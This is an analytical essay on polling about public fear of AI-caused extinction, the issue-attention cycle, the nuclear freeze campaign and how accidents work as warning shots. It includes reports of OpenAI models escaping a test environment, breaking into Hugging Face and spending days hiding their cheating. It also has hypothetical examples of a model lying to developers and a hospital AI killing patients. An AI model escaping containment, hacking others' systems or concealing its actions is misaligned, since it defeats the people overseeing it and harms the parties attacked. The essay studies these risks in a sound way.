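Most experiments that test messages end within an hour, so they can't show whether worry lasts. Pollsters can find out by asking the same question for years. In the United States, the share of people worried that AI would end humanity was about the same in spring 2026 as in spring 2023. After a series of public warnings in September 2026, several polls found that most respondents were worried. Even so, very few voters have made the danger a priority.

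### One question, asked for three years

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI could wipe out humanity. In April 2023, shortly after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The share was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% a year later, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* Concern then recovered (YouGov, 2025) and had not fallen back by the following spring (YouGov, 2026).

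| When | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The recent polls each had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about four points. A difference between two polls of that size is unlikely to be due to chance if it is more than five points. The fall between April 2023 and late 2024 was larger than that, and so was the recovery by June 2025. The differences between 43%, 45% and 46% could easily be due to chance.

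Concern was therefore roughly the same after three years of warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares's book can't explain the recovery, because it came out in September 2025, three months after the figure had returned to 43%. The two-point rise after the book could easily be chance. Public worry about extinction seems fairly durable, but this series contains little evidence that advocates had increased it by spring 2026.

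More general wariness of AI has lasted better. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports, year by year, the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Adults under 30 started out less concerned than older adults but have been catching up, with their share rising from 39% in 2024 to 55% in June 2026.

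Gallup (2026) reports a less steady trend, with Americans' attitudes to AI improving for two years and then becoming less positive in 2026. Gallup and Bentley University asked about different topics, such as how businesses use AI, so both trends could be accurate. Gallup also found the sharpest recent change among young adults.

"Fear" may be too strong a word for much of the public's concern about AI. In its spring 2026 survey, YouGov let people choose any number of words to describe how they felt about advances in AI. The most common choices were "cautious" (54%) and "concerned" (47%). Only 23% chose "scared".

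### How wording moves the number

Poll results on AI and extinction vary widely with the wording of the question. The table shows five versions, all put to Americans within about 15 months.

| What respondents said | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They are concerned that AI will end the human race | June 2025 | 43% |
| AI is one of the three likeliest causes of human extinction | August 2025 | 16% |
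| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | May–June 2026 | 27% |
| There is at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity | September 2026 | 63% |
| They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% |

Time cannot explain much of the gap between the first two results, because YouGov conducted both surveys in the same summer. In the August survey, YouGov (2025) let people pick up to three possible causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%, a pandemic with 26% and an asteroid with 22%. Someone can worry about AI and still think three other things are more likely to kill everyone.

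People sound more pessimistic when they can judge each danger separately than when they have to choose between them. In 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction, and 44% of people said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 25% said the same of an alien invasion. When YouGov made people choose in August 2025, only 2% picked aliens. It is hard to believe that a quarter of Americans expect aliens to kill everyone, so some of the 44% probably meant only that they couldn't rule out extinction by AI.

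Small changes to a question's wording or order matter less. YouGov also tried a different wording and order for its question about concern in 2023, and 46% were again concerned. In another survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race instead of AI, and 41% were concerned. Since AI is a technology, at least as many people should be worried when asked about "a technology" as when asked about AI. The difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that people react to the subject a question brings to mind more than they reason from their beliefs.

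The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, because people who think extinction very unlikely may or may not call themselves concerned. This ambiguity matters less for the trend, as long as people interpret the question roughly the same way each time.

These wording effects matter when judging a much steeper reported fall in concern. The Seismic Foundation, which helped run the test of 18 messages, surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries. Advocates of campaigning on everyday harms use its work to argue that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. That 31-point drop is three times the largest fall in YouGov's series, and Pew's figure hardly moved after 2023.

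The drop from 67% to 36% shows a real decline only if both figures come from the same question, put to similar people in the same countries. A change of question could produce most of the drop, since YouGov's results in the summer of 2025 differed by 27 points for that reason alone. Some decline may still have happened, because YouGov's figure fell between 2023 and late 2024, and people in other countries may have become calmer while Americans did not. Losing control of AI is also a different danger from extinction, and someone might stop worrying about one before the other. But without matching questions, the drop is weak evidence that warnings about extinction have failed.

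### The warnings of September 2026

Public attention to AI and extinction rose sharply in September 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the risk of extinction within a decade, though he judged current models low-risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

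The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll of 2,064 American adults, conducted for Politico by the London polling company Public First between 13 and 15 September. When asked about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate, which together make up the 63% in the table above. 48% thought AI was already good enough and wanted to pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits.

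In the same poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it. About half as many (26%) thought the leaders were trying to make their products look powerful or important. A sizeable minority of the public therefore agrees with Vinsel's idea of criti-hype.

Other pollsters found similar unease. Most people told CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) that they worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and the public preferred slowing development to stopping it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll at the end of the month, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed them down. By 8 October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think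 artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

These figures are all high, but measuring a rise requires an earlier answer to the same question. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides one. Concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The increase among liberals is too large to be sampling error, but it could have happened at any point in those three years, so September's warnings may have caused only part of it.

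In March 2026, 55% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). At the end of September the figure was 53%, so the warnings about extinction did not noticeably change what people expected from AI in their own lives. Respondents to the September poll were also more worried about human misuse than about AI agents acting by themselves, even though most of that month's warnings had been about AI itself.

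It is too early to know how long the worry will last. These polls all took place within about five weeks of the warnings, and the October result is about the pace of development, which people could dislike solely because they worry about jobs. After April 2023, YouGov's figure took about 20 months to fall ten points, and a decline that slow would be hard to detect by December 2026. YouGov and Quinnipiac could test this better by repeating their September questions word for word during 2027, preferably in a month without another high-profile resignation.

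### Why so few people vote on it

People can worry about extinction while worrying much more about other effects of AI. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 18% of respondents were very concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. At least twice as many were very concerned about each of the 15 other possible effects in the survey. The share was highest for fake videos and audio, at 63%. It was 54% for the erosion of privacy, 45% for the replacement of human jobs, and 37% for the reinforcement of social biases, the lowest of the 15.

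AI's salience may also stay low because few people expect it to have a large effect on them personally. In the same survey, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. Among people with jobs, 36% were concerned that they would lose work or pay because of AI, almost the same as the 35% YouGov found in July 2023.

The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters around the start of June 2026. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but did not rank it among their top two issues. Only about 2% thought extinction was likely and ranked AI in their top two.

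| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Extinction not likely, or unsure | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About a third of the voters who ranked AI highly thought extinction was likely, compared with 27% of the others. Because of rounding, the first figure could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half. Still, the table suggests that believing AI will probably kill everyone makes a person little more likely to treat it as a top political issue. Most who ranked it highly must have had other reasons, such as concern about jobs.

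Lakshya Jain, who discussed the results, compared this with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, polls showed that Americans opposed the idea, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. The example shows that an opinion with little influence on elections can become important within months. But the court's decision immediately limited some women's access to abortion, and its opponents could vote in state referendums that same year. A warning about superintelligence has no such immediate effect on voters' lives. The Argument found a similar pattern on jobs, where voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

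Street protest has been small as well. PauseAI's demonstration in London in February 2026 drew about 300 people, and the organisers considered it a major step forward because it was the group's largest yet. At about the same time, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project failed. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The protest was also seven months before the September warnings, and a demonstration now might be larger.

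The midterm elections in November gave voters their first chance to act on those warnings. Mills reported that AI came last among the things that decided people's votes, at 1%. Less than two months earlier, 17% of adults had told Public First that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. Either most of these people did not mean it literally, or they saw nothing on the ballot that would help.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, notes that candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. An issue cannot easily decide a vote when both candidates take the same side. These issues also do not include extinction, so voters worried about it may have had no candidate to support.

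Politicians may still give AI a higher priority than voters do. WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda of the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both houses. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong legislation had become much more likely. Any law would still need Trump's signature. The article also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry had done badly and pro-safety groups well. That could partly be luck, since a group's results depend heavily on which candidates it happened to back in a year of large Democratic gains.

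### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs gave a general reason to expect public attention to fade even when a problem remains. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he argued that many domestic problems in America go through five stages, which he called the issue-attention cycle:

1. **Before discovery.** The problem exists and may alarm experts, but the public pays little attention.
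2. **Alarm and enthusiasm.** A dramatic event makes people notice the problem, and they believe society can solve it quickly.
3. **Counting the cost.** People realise that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices, often from those who benefit from the way things are.
4. **Decline.** Some people become discouraged, others feel threatened by the subject or bored with it, and a newer issue takes its place.
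5. **Afterwards.** The problem receives little attention, with occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes from the second stage often continue to work on it.

Downs thought a problem was likely to follow this course when most people do not suffer from it much in daily life, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting enough to hold an audience for long.

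The risk of extinction from AI meets the first condition, because nobody is suffering from it now. It also meets the second, since many people find AI useful and its makers are rich. It may not meet the third, because AI keeps producing dramatic events, such as the July attack on Hugging Face, and each new model gives journalists another reason to return to the subject. Downs expected interest in the environment to fade more slowly than interest in most issues, partly because people could see and smell pollution.

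So far, the polls fit his cycle only loosely. YouGov's figure fell after the alarm of 2023 but then recovered, and Pew's measure never fell back. The cycle describes attention, and people can stop following an issue without changing their minds about it, as they did with climate change during the pandemic. The third stage would be a harder test of public concern about AI. When Quinnipiac asked about safety standards, it mentioned slower development as a drawback, and 86% still supported them. It did not ask whether people would give up a new cancer drug, or accept the risk of China building the most powerful systems first.

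A weakness of Downs's theory is that it has no timetable. A defender can say the cycle is working as expected whether attention falls after two years, falls after ten, or revives and falls again. The theory is more useful as a warning to campaigners that enthusiasm may not last than as a forecast of when it will end.

### The rise and fall of the nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s is a good comparison because campaigners also warned that technology could destroy civilisation. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union should both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea was easy to explain and did not require either country to disarm first.

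| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1980 | Forsberg publishes the proposal, and voters in western Massachusetts endorse it |
| June 1982 | Up to a million people rally in New York against the arms race |
| August 1982 | The House of Representatives rejects a freeze resolution by two votes |
| November 1982 | Voters support a freeze in eight of the nine states that hold referendums on it |
| May 1983 | The House passes a resolution for a freeze, by 278 votes to 149 |
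| October 1983 | The Senate rejects a freeze |
| November 1984 | President Reagan, who opposes a freeze, wins 49 states |
| 1987 | The Freeze campaign merges with SANE, an older peace group |

The nuclear freeze movement went from a proposal to one of the largest protests in American history in about two years. It lost momentum almost as quickly, and by the mid-1980s it was no longer a major force in national politics. Public support held up better, with polls regularly finding that more than 70% of Americans favoured a freeze, including around the 1984 election. Reagan's Democratic opponent, Walter Mondale, supported a freeze and lost badly. Millions of people who agreed with the campaign evidently voted on other issues, as most Americans who worry about AI did in November 2026.

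Downs's cycle describes the speed of this rise and fall well but explains the cause less convincingly, because most Americans never decided that a freeze would cost too much. The campaign had no obvious next steps after the Senate vote, and Reagan made its message seem less urgent by opening talks on strategic weapons in 1982 and speaking more about peace. In January 1984 he told Congress that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". A government can therefore reduce public pressure by appearing to act, well before anyone knows whether its actions will work.

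The campaign never achieved a freeze, though it may have influenced later nuclear policy. In 1985 Congress limited the MX, a new long-range missile, to 50, half the number Reagan wanted. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit for the change in American policy. Others give more credit to Gorbachev, to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons or to the military build-up that the movement had opposed. The disagreement is hard to settle because all these influences were present at the same time.

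In some respects, advocates of a halt to AI start from a weaker position than the nuclear freeze campaign did. Nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, and the freeze campaign filled Central Park, whereas PauseAI's largest protest would have fitted into a school hall. The freeze also asked governments to stop adding to arsenals that few people liked having, while a halt to AI would deny people future products they want. But AI may keep giving the public new reasons to pay attention, and it already affects people's work and children in a way that nuclear missiles in silos did not.

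Duration is a more serious problem, because the halt that MIRI wants might have to last for decades, and the freeze campaign kept up its pressure for only a few years. A halt could outlast public alarm if governments wrote it into a treaty while alarm was high, with inspectors and budgets that did not depend on public opinion. The 1987 missile treaty remained in force long after the protests ended, until the United States withdrew from it in 2019.

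## What small accidents do to the argument about long-term risk

Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle begins with a dramatic event, and many people who fear extinction expect AI to cause one. They hope an accident with limited damage will alarm the public while there is still time to act. Such an accident could help their campaign without strengthening their argument much, because an event can frighten millions of people and still be weak evidence that AI could kill everyone.

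### Accidents, warnings and alarms

People use several terms for these events, often loosely. The table explains four of them, with an invented example of each.

| Term | What makes an event count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Small accident | It does little or no damage but becomes public | A delivery robot knocks over a cyclist, and newspapers report it |
| Warning sign | It makes people more concerned about existential risk | A model lies to its developers in a test, and readers of the results start to worry |
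| Warning shot | It leads people to act against the larger risk | An AI agent closes a port for a day, and governments agree to limit the next models |
| Fire alarm | It shows everyone that others also think it is time to act | Several governments declare an emergency, and nobody feels foolish for joining in |

Some writers use "warning shot" more strictly. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) quotes a definition that covers only global catastrophes, so an accident that killed nobody would not count even if it led to a treaty. The broader meaning in the table is more common in debates about AI, but it depends on what people do after an event, so anyone who calls an accident a warning shot on the day it happens is predicting how people will respond.

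Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that advanced AI would have no fire alarm, meaning no event that would make it socially acceptable to act on the risk. He drew on a 1960s psychology experiment in which smoke drifted into a waiting room. Three-quarters of people who were alone reported the smoke, but only a tenth did when two other people in the room ignored it. A fire alarm solves this problem by making it socially acceptable to leave, even for someone who has already smelled smoke.

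### How much an accident should change a belief

An accident can affect the argument about long-term risk by providing evidence, drawing attention, helping engineers learn how to prevent the next one, or reassuring people because it did little harm.

How strongly an accident supports the case for a larger risk depends on how much more likely the accident was if that risk is real than if it isn't. Suppose Maria thinks there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI with disastrous results. She also thinks that a certain kind of accident had a 60% chance of happening by now if that risk is real, and a 40% chance if it isn't. The table applies her beliefs to 1,000 imaginary worlds.

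| | Accident | No accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large risk is real | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Large risk is not real | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

If the accident happens, Maria is in one of the 420 worlds in the first column. The risk is real in 60 of them, so her belief should rise from 10% to about 14%. If the accident doesn't happen, the risk is real in 40 of 580 worlds, so her belief should fall to about 7%. Anyone who counts an accident as evidence of danger must therefore also count a long period without one as evidence of safety.

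This calculation applies Bayes' theorem, and the result depends on the ratio of the two chances, here 60 to 40, or 1.5. The next table shows how other ratios affect people who start with different beliefs.

| Accident's chance if the risk is real, divided by its chance if not | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 14% | 60% |
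| 3 | 3% | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 9% | 53% | 91% |

A sceptic and a believer can therefore both respond correctly to the same accident and still disagree widely. A second accident with a ratio of 1.5 would raise Maria's estimate from 14% to 20%, but only if it were independent of the first. If the same faulty software caused both accidents, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

If the ratio is below 1, the accident should lower the belief. Suppose Maria had expected the first AI agent to escape from a laboratory to copy itself around the world and start acquiring money. If it sends a rude email and stops, she learns that an escaped agent can be less dangerous than she thought. An accident can also reduce the danger itself, if it leads a company to replace methods that would have failed disastrously later. In that case Maria should lower her estimate of the risk, even though the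 accident was evidence that the old methods were unsafe.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to keep the ratio close to 1 for clumsy accidents. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for their book, they argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a mistake that let people stop it in time. If they are right, a weak system's failed escape is little evidence of what a superintelligence would do, and the failure is not reassuring either.

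### Lessons for engineers, and false comfort

Some people think accidents are useful mainly to engineers. They usually compare AI to aviation, where governments already wanted safe aircraft and investigators made flying safer by examining each crash in detail and correcting its causes. On this view, researchers can learn only so much about AI from theory, and a real failure gives them something to study and reproduce under controlled conditions.

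If Anyone Builds It replies that AI companies cannot yet learn in this way. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to particular wires and materials, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. When a model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what produced it. Companies can still learn a good deal about security from an accident, such as how a model got out and why nobody noticed sooner, but improving security does not explain what led the model to break out.

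People can also draw the wrong lesson from an accident that did little harm. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, NASA had seen damage to the rubber seals in its booster rockets on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. If every escape by an AI agent had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, there would still be an 82% chance that the first 20 would all be harmless, so a harmless run of that length would be little reason to relax about the next one.

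### Eight conditions for a successful warning shot

In 2026, researchers who share MIRI's view of superintelligence proposed eight criteria for predicting whether an event would lead to effective action:

1. **Likely.** The event has a realistic chance of happening.
2. **Timely.** It happens early enough for governments to prevent something worse.
3. **Visceral.** It makes a strong impression on people.
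4. **Sudden.** It happens quickly enough to create a shared moment, so that people do not gradually get used to it.
5. **Unexpected.** It surprises people enough to make them reconsider what they believe.
6. **Attributed to AI.** People think AI caused it, whether or not that is true.
7. **Backlash.** It turns people against further AI development.
8. **Response ready.** Someone has already prepared a credible policy and can argue for it.

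The researchers applied the first seven criteria to several possible events. They left out the eighth because it depends more on the work of advocates than on the event. None of the events did well on all seven.

| Event | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic created with AI's help | Visceral, sudden and unexpected | Hard to trace to AI, and governments might want more AI to fight it |
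| AI in military command | Already in use | Mostly secret and gradual, and generals find it useful |
| Armed robots used against people | Shocking to watch | Gradual, and people may blame the police or the manufacturer |
| A leap in drone software | Could alarm security officials | May look like normal progress, and armies would want it |
| A cyberattack on essential services | Likely, easy to notice and probably traceable to AI | Few would be surprised, and the remedy may be more AI for defence |

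Two older cyberattacks show that public impact does not always match technical seriousness. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but never reached the pipeline's controls. The company stopped pumping anyway, and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol.

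The researchers concluded that an effective warning shot may never come, and that governments should act now. But their criteria for success are demanding. The seventh counts an event as a failure if it leads people to improve hospitals or computer security instead of opposing AI. Someone who agrees with Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan about resilience would call the same response a success. The criteria are also unweighted, so they don't determine whether strong backlash makes up for weak surprise.

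### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident", tightened its internal controls even though this slowed research, and brought in outside experts to examine what the models had done. Fortune (2026) describes a 23-page report from Hugging Face and strong pressure on OpenAI to share what it had learned. The engineering lessons therefore reached other companies fairly quickly.

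Experts disagreed about the lesson. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) collected reactions from the day after OpenAI's announcement. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI systems, wanted people to take loss of control seriously. Jake Williams, a security researcher, strongly suspected an ordinary failure of OpenAI's controls and asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wanted wider access to models without restrictions, because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked legitimate work on the attack. His company had turned to a Chinese model. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, expected governments to restrict models that lack such safeguards.

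For someone in Maria's position, the details are mixed evidence. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards and set them a hacking test, so a break-in was fairly likely whether or not AI will ever threaten humanity. OpenAI also described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal. But Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told a Senate hearing that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). People who fear a loss of control had predicted such concealment. A ratio somewhat above 1.5 seems reasonable, but no one has a good way to measure it.

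Politicians responded in two bursts, with most of the activity in September.

| Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| 22 July | Two members of Congress propose the AI Kill Switch Act |
| Week of 7 September | Senator Bernie Sanders announces a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a regulator sets safety rules |
| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asks OpenAI to give federal security agencies information about its models |
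| 29 September | A legal campaign group sues OpenAI to stop its agents entering other people's computers |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on rogue AI agents |

Hawley's investigation began seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement but only two days after Jacob Coxon said he was leaving Anthropic. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that lawmakers seemed to be responding to Coxon as well as to the attack. Hawley also used recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The attack gave politicians a concrete case to investigate, but they might not have done so without the September warnings.

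*A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and called it reckless to continue testing after someone had detected the behaviour. At the hearing, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend, Hawley argued that companies should pay for damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor, suggested strict liability (responsibility without proof of fault) when AI agents injure people or damage essential services. Two other senators, one from each party, worried that restrictions would help China. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, answered that a government that controls the internet as tightly as China's was unlikely to let rogue agents operate freely.

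The attack does not fully explain this activity. Kahn and Forlini report that the Trump administration had been moving away from its hands-off policy since April, when an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities alarmed security officials. In June Trump invited companies to let the government test models before release, and officials briefly restricted exports of two Anthropic models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, thought the attack might not produce regulation by itself but could add to the effect of such earlier shocks.

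The eight criteria help explain this mixed response. The researchers who proposed them left rogue AI systems for later study, so all the grades in the next table are judgements made for this comparison.

| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Pass | It happened |
| Timely | Probably pass | Governments could still act, though models have improved quickly since |
| Visceral | Uncertain | The story horrified many participants in Engagious' tests, but nobody died and few had heard of it |
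| Sudden | Pass | The public learned of it within days |
| Unexpected | Uncertain | Specialists had predicted it, while many others had dismissed the idea as science fiction |
| Attributed to AI | Pass | OpenAI said its own models were responsible |
| Backlash | Uncertain | Some politicians wanted a pause, while others wanted better defences or feared losing to China |
| Response ready | Uncertain | Proposals for testing and incident reports existed, but no government was ready to enforce a worldwide halt |

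### What the polls can tell about the attack

Public opinion was fairly steady in the weeks before the attack became widely known. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July. It found that 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years and 68% thought the government did too little to regulate it. Neither figure had changed significantly since the spring.

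The clearest later results come from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), in which 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The survey began on 18 September, after Coxon's resignation and the other warnings that month, so its results don't isolate the effect of the attack. However, worry about extinction has risen since 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives, which suggests that the attack did not frighten the public generally.

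Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) surveyed 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August, and OpenAI made its announcement during that period. The survey found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. If interviews took place at an even rate, about 2,900 people answered before the announcement and 2,200 after it. Comparing the two groups could reveal a change as small as three percentage points, provided that similar people answered in both periods. The September warnings could not have affected the results because the survey had already ended.

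### The death of Adam Raine

Harm to one family can have a larger political effect than an attack on a technology company. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over their son's suicide in August 2025, and searches for AI regulation rose after the case became public. In September, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies about chatbots that act as companions to children. Adam's father testified before a Senate subcommittee, and OpenAI introduced parental controls.

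In October California passed a law on companion chatbots. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. The Raine case helped build support for the law, but a state senator had introduced the bill in January 2025, while Adam was still alive, after the death of a teenager in Florida. Legislators therefore already had a bill when the public began to demand a response.

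The Raine case meets most of the eight criteria better than the attack on Hugging Face does. It was visceral, people connected it with AI, it turned some of them against the companies, and a bill already existed. Yet the resulting law does almost nothing about loss of control. The criteria do not include whether an event resembles the larger danger, which is a serious omission. AI Impacts, by contrast, grades past accidents by their relevance as well as their harm.

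The case has some bearing on long-term risk. OpenAI presumably didn't want its product to encourage suicide, so if the family's allegations are correct, the company failed to control what its model said to a vulnerable user. That failure would be likely whether or not a future system could threaten humanity, so the ratio in Maria's calculation is probably close to 1.

Rules on children and chatbots could still make it easier to control larger risks. A regulator that receives reports about chatbots will hire people who understand AI, and a court that holds a company liable for one death sets a precedent for other cases. Politicians may also stay interested in AI. Hawley chaired the hearing at which Adam's father spoke, and a year later he was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. This is weak evidence, however, because Hawley is only one senator and has long been hostile to large technology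 companies.

Such rules could instead satisfy the demand for action. A legislator who has voted to protect children can tell worried voters that the problem is under control, much as Reagan's arms talks made a nuclear freeze seem less urgent. California's record in 2025 gives this idea little support. Two weeks before he signed the chatbot law, Governor Newsom signed one that requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. But both bills were well advanced before the Raine lawsuit, so a child-safety law could still weaken support for a later law on catastrophic risks.

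Congress has struggled to pass anything. ABC News notes that a bill on children's internet safety has repeatedly stalled despite support from both parties. A federal rule for chatbots would be more useful against larger risks if it also covered the models that companies use only internally.

### Three Mile Island

Some AI security experts had long said it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make politicians act. In March 1979 a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melted down and released some radioactive gas. AI Impacts describes the harm as too small to measure. American companies then did not start building a new nuclear plant for decades, which at first sight looks like a result of the accident.

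The Three Mile Island accident reinforced a decline in the US nuclear industry that had already begun. The United States had created a stronger nuclear regulator in 1975, safety rules were becoming stricter, and companies had cancelled many planned reactors because of rising costs and slower growth in demand for electricity. An organised anti-nuclear movement already existed. By coincidence, *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before the accident. Nobody can say with confidence what would have happened without the accident.

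Other cases listed by AI Impacts show how loosely the size of a response follows the amount of harm.

| Event | Harm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Too small to measure | Stricter rules for an industry already in trouble |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Significant in some regions | A worldwide treaty to phase out the chemicals responsible |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Catastrophic nearby | Italy closed its nuclear plants, and countries agreed to two treaties on nuclear accidents |
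| Cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997 | None | Growing European opposition to genetically modified food |
| COVID-19, which may have come from a laboratory | Millions of deaths | No significant change in policy on dangerous virus research |

The Dolly example shows that people can react strongly to an event with little relevance to the danger they fear, since Dolly was a cloned sheep and not a genetically modified crop. However, the list is not a fair sample of accidents, because it consists of events that somebody remembered as warning signs and leaves out most of those that people ignored. AI Impacts also warns that it studied some of the examples less thoroughly than others.

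During the accident at Three Mile Island, operators misunderstood what was happening in the reactor, so regulators demanded better training and clearer control rooms. The industry set up an institute to inspect plants and share lessons, and no American power reactor has melted down since. Those improvements did not protect the Soviet Union, where a reactor of a different design exploded at Chernobyl seven years after Three Mile Island. If American AI companies were the only ones to learn from the attack on Hugging Face, a similar accident could still happen elsewhere.

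AI would probably be harder to stop than nuclear power. A company that cancelled a reactor in 1980 could burn coal instead, and it did not expect another country to gain control of the world by building one first. The response to Three Mile Island also did harm where coal replaced nuclear power, since coal kills many people through air pollution and warms the climate. A strong public reaction to an AI accident could likewise block a useful medical system while leaving a dangerous laboratory open.

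### Whether people need an accident at all

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thinks accidents persuade only people who already understand what they mean. She imagines a hospital AI that kills thousands of intensive-care patients because it calculates that their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames faulty software, and families suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have stopped following the story. Elmore thinks it is callous and mistaken to hope for such a disaster, and that campaigners have to explain the danger beforehand.

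The record of Three Mile Island supports Elmore's argument, because a movement and a regulator were already in place. There was less of the confusion she describes after the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI identified its own models within days. But she may be wrong that preparation is always necessary. She felt a jolt of alarm when she first saw ChatGPT hold a conversation, and most people who were surprised by the ozone hole knew little about atmospheric chemistry.

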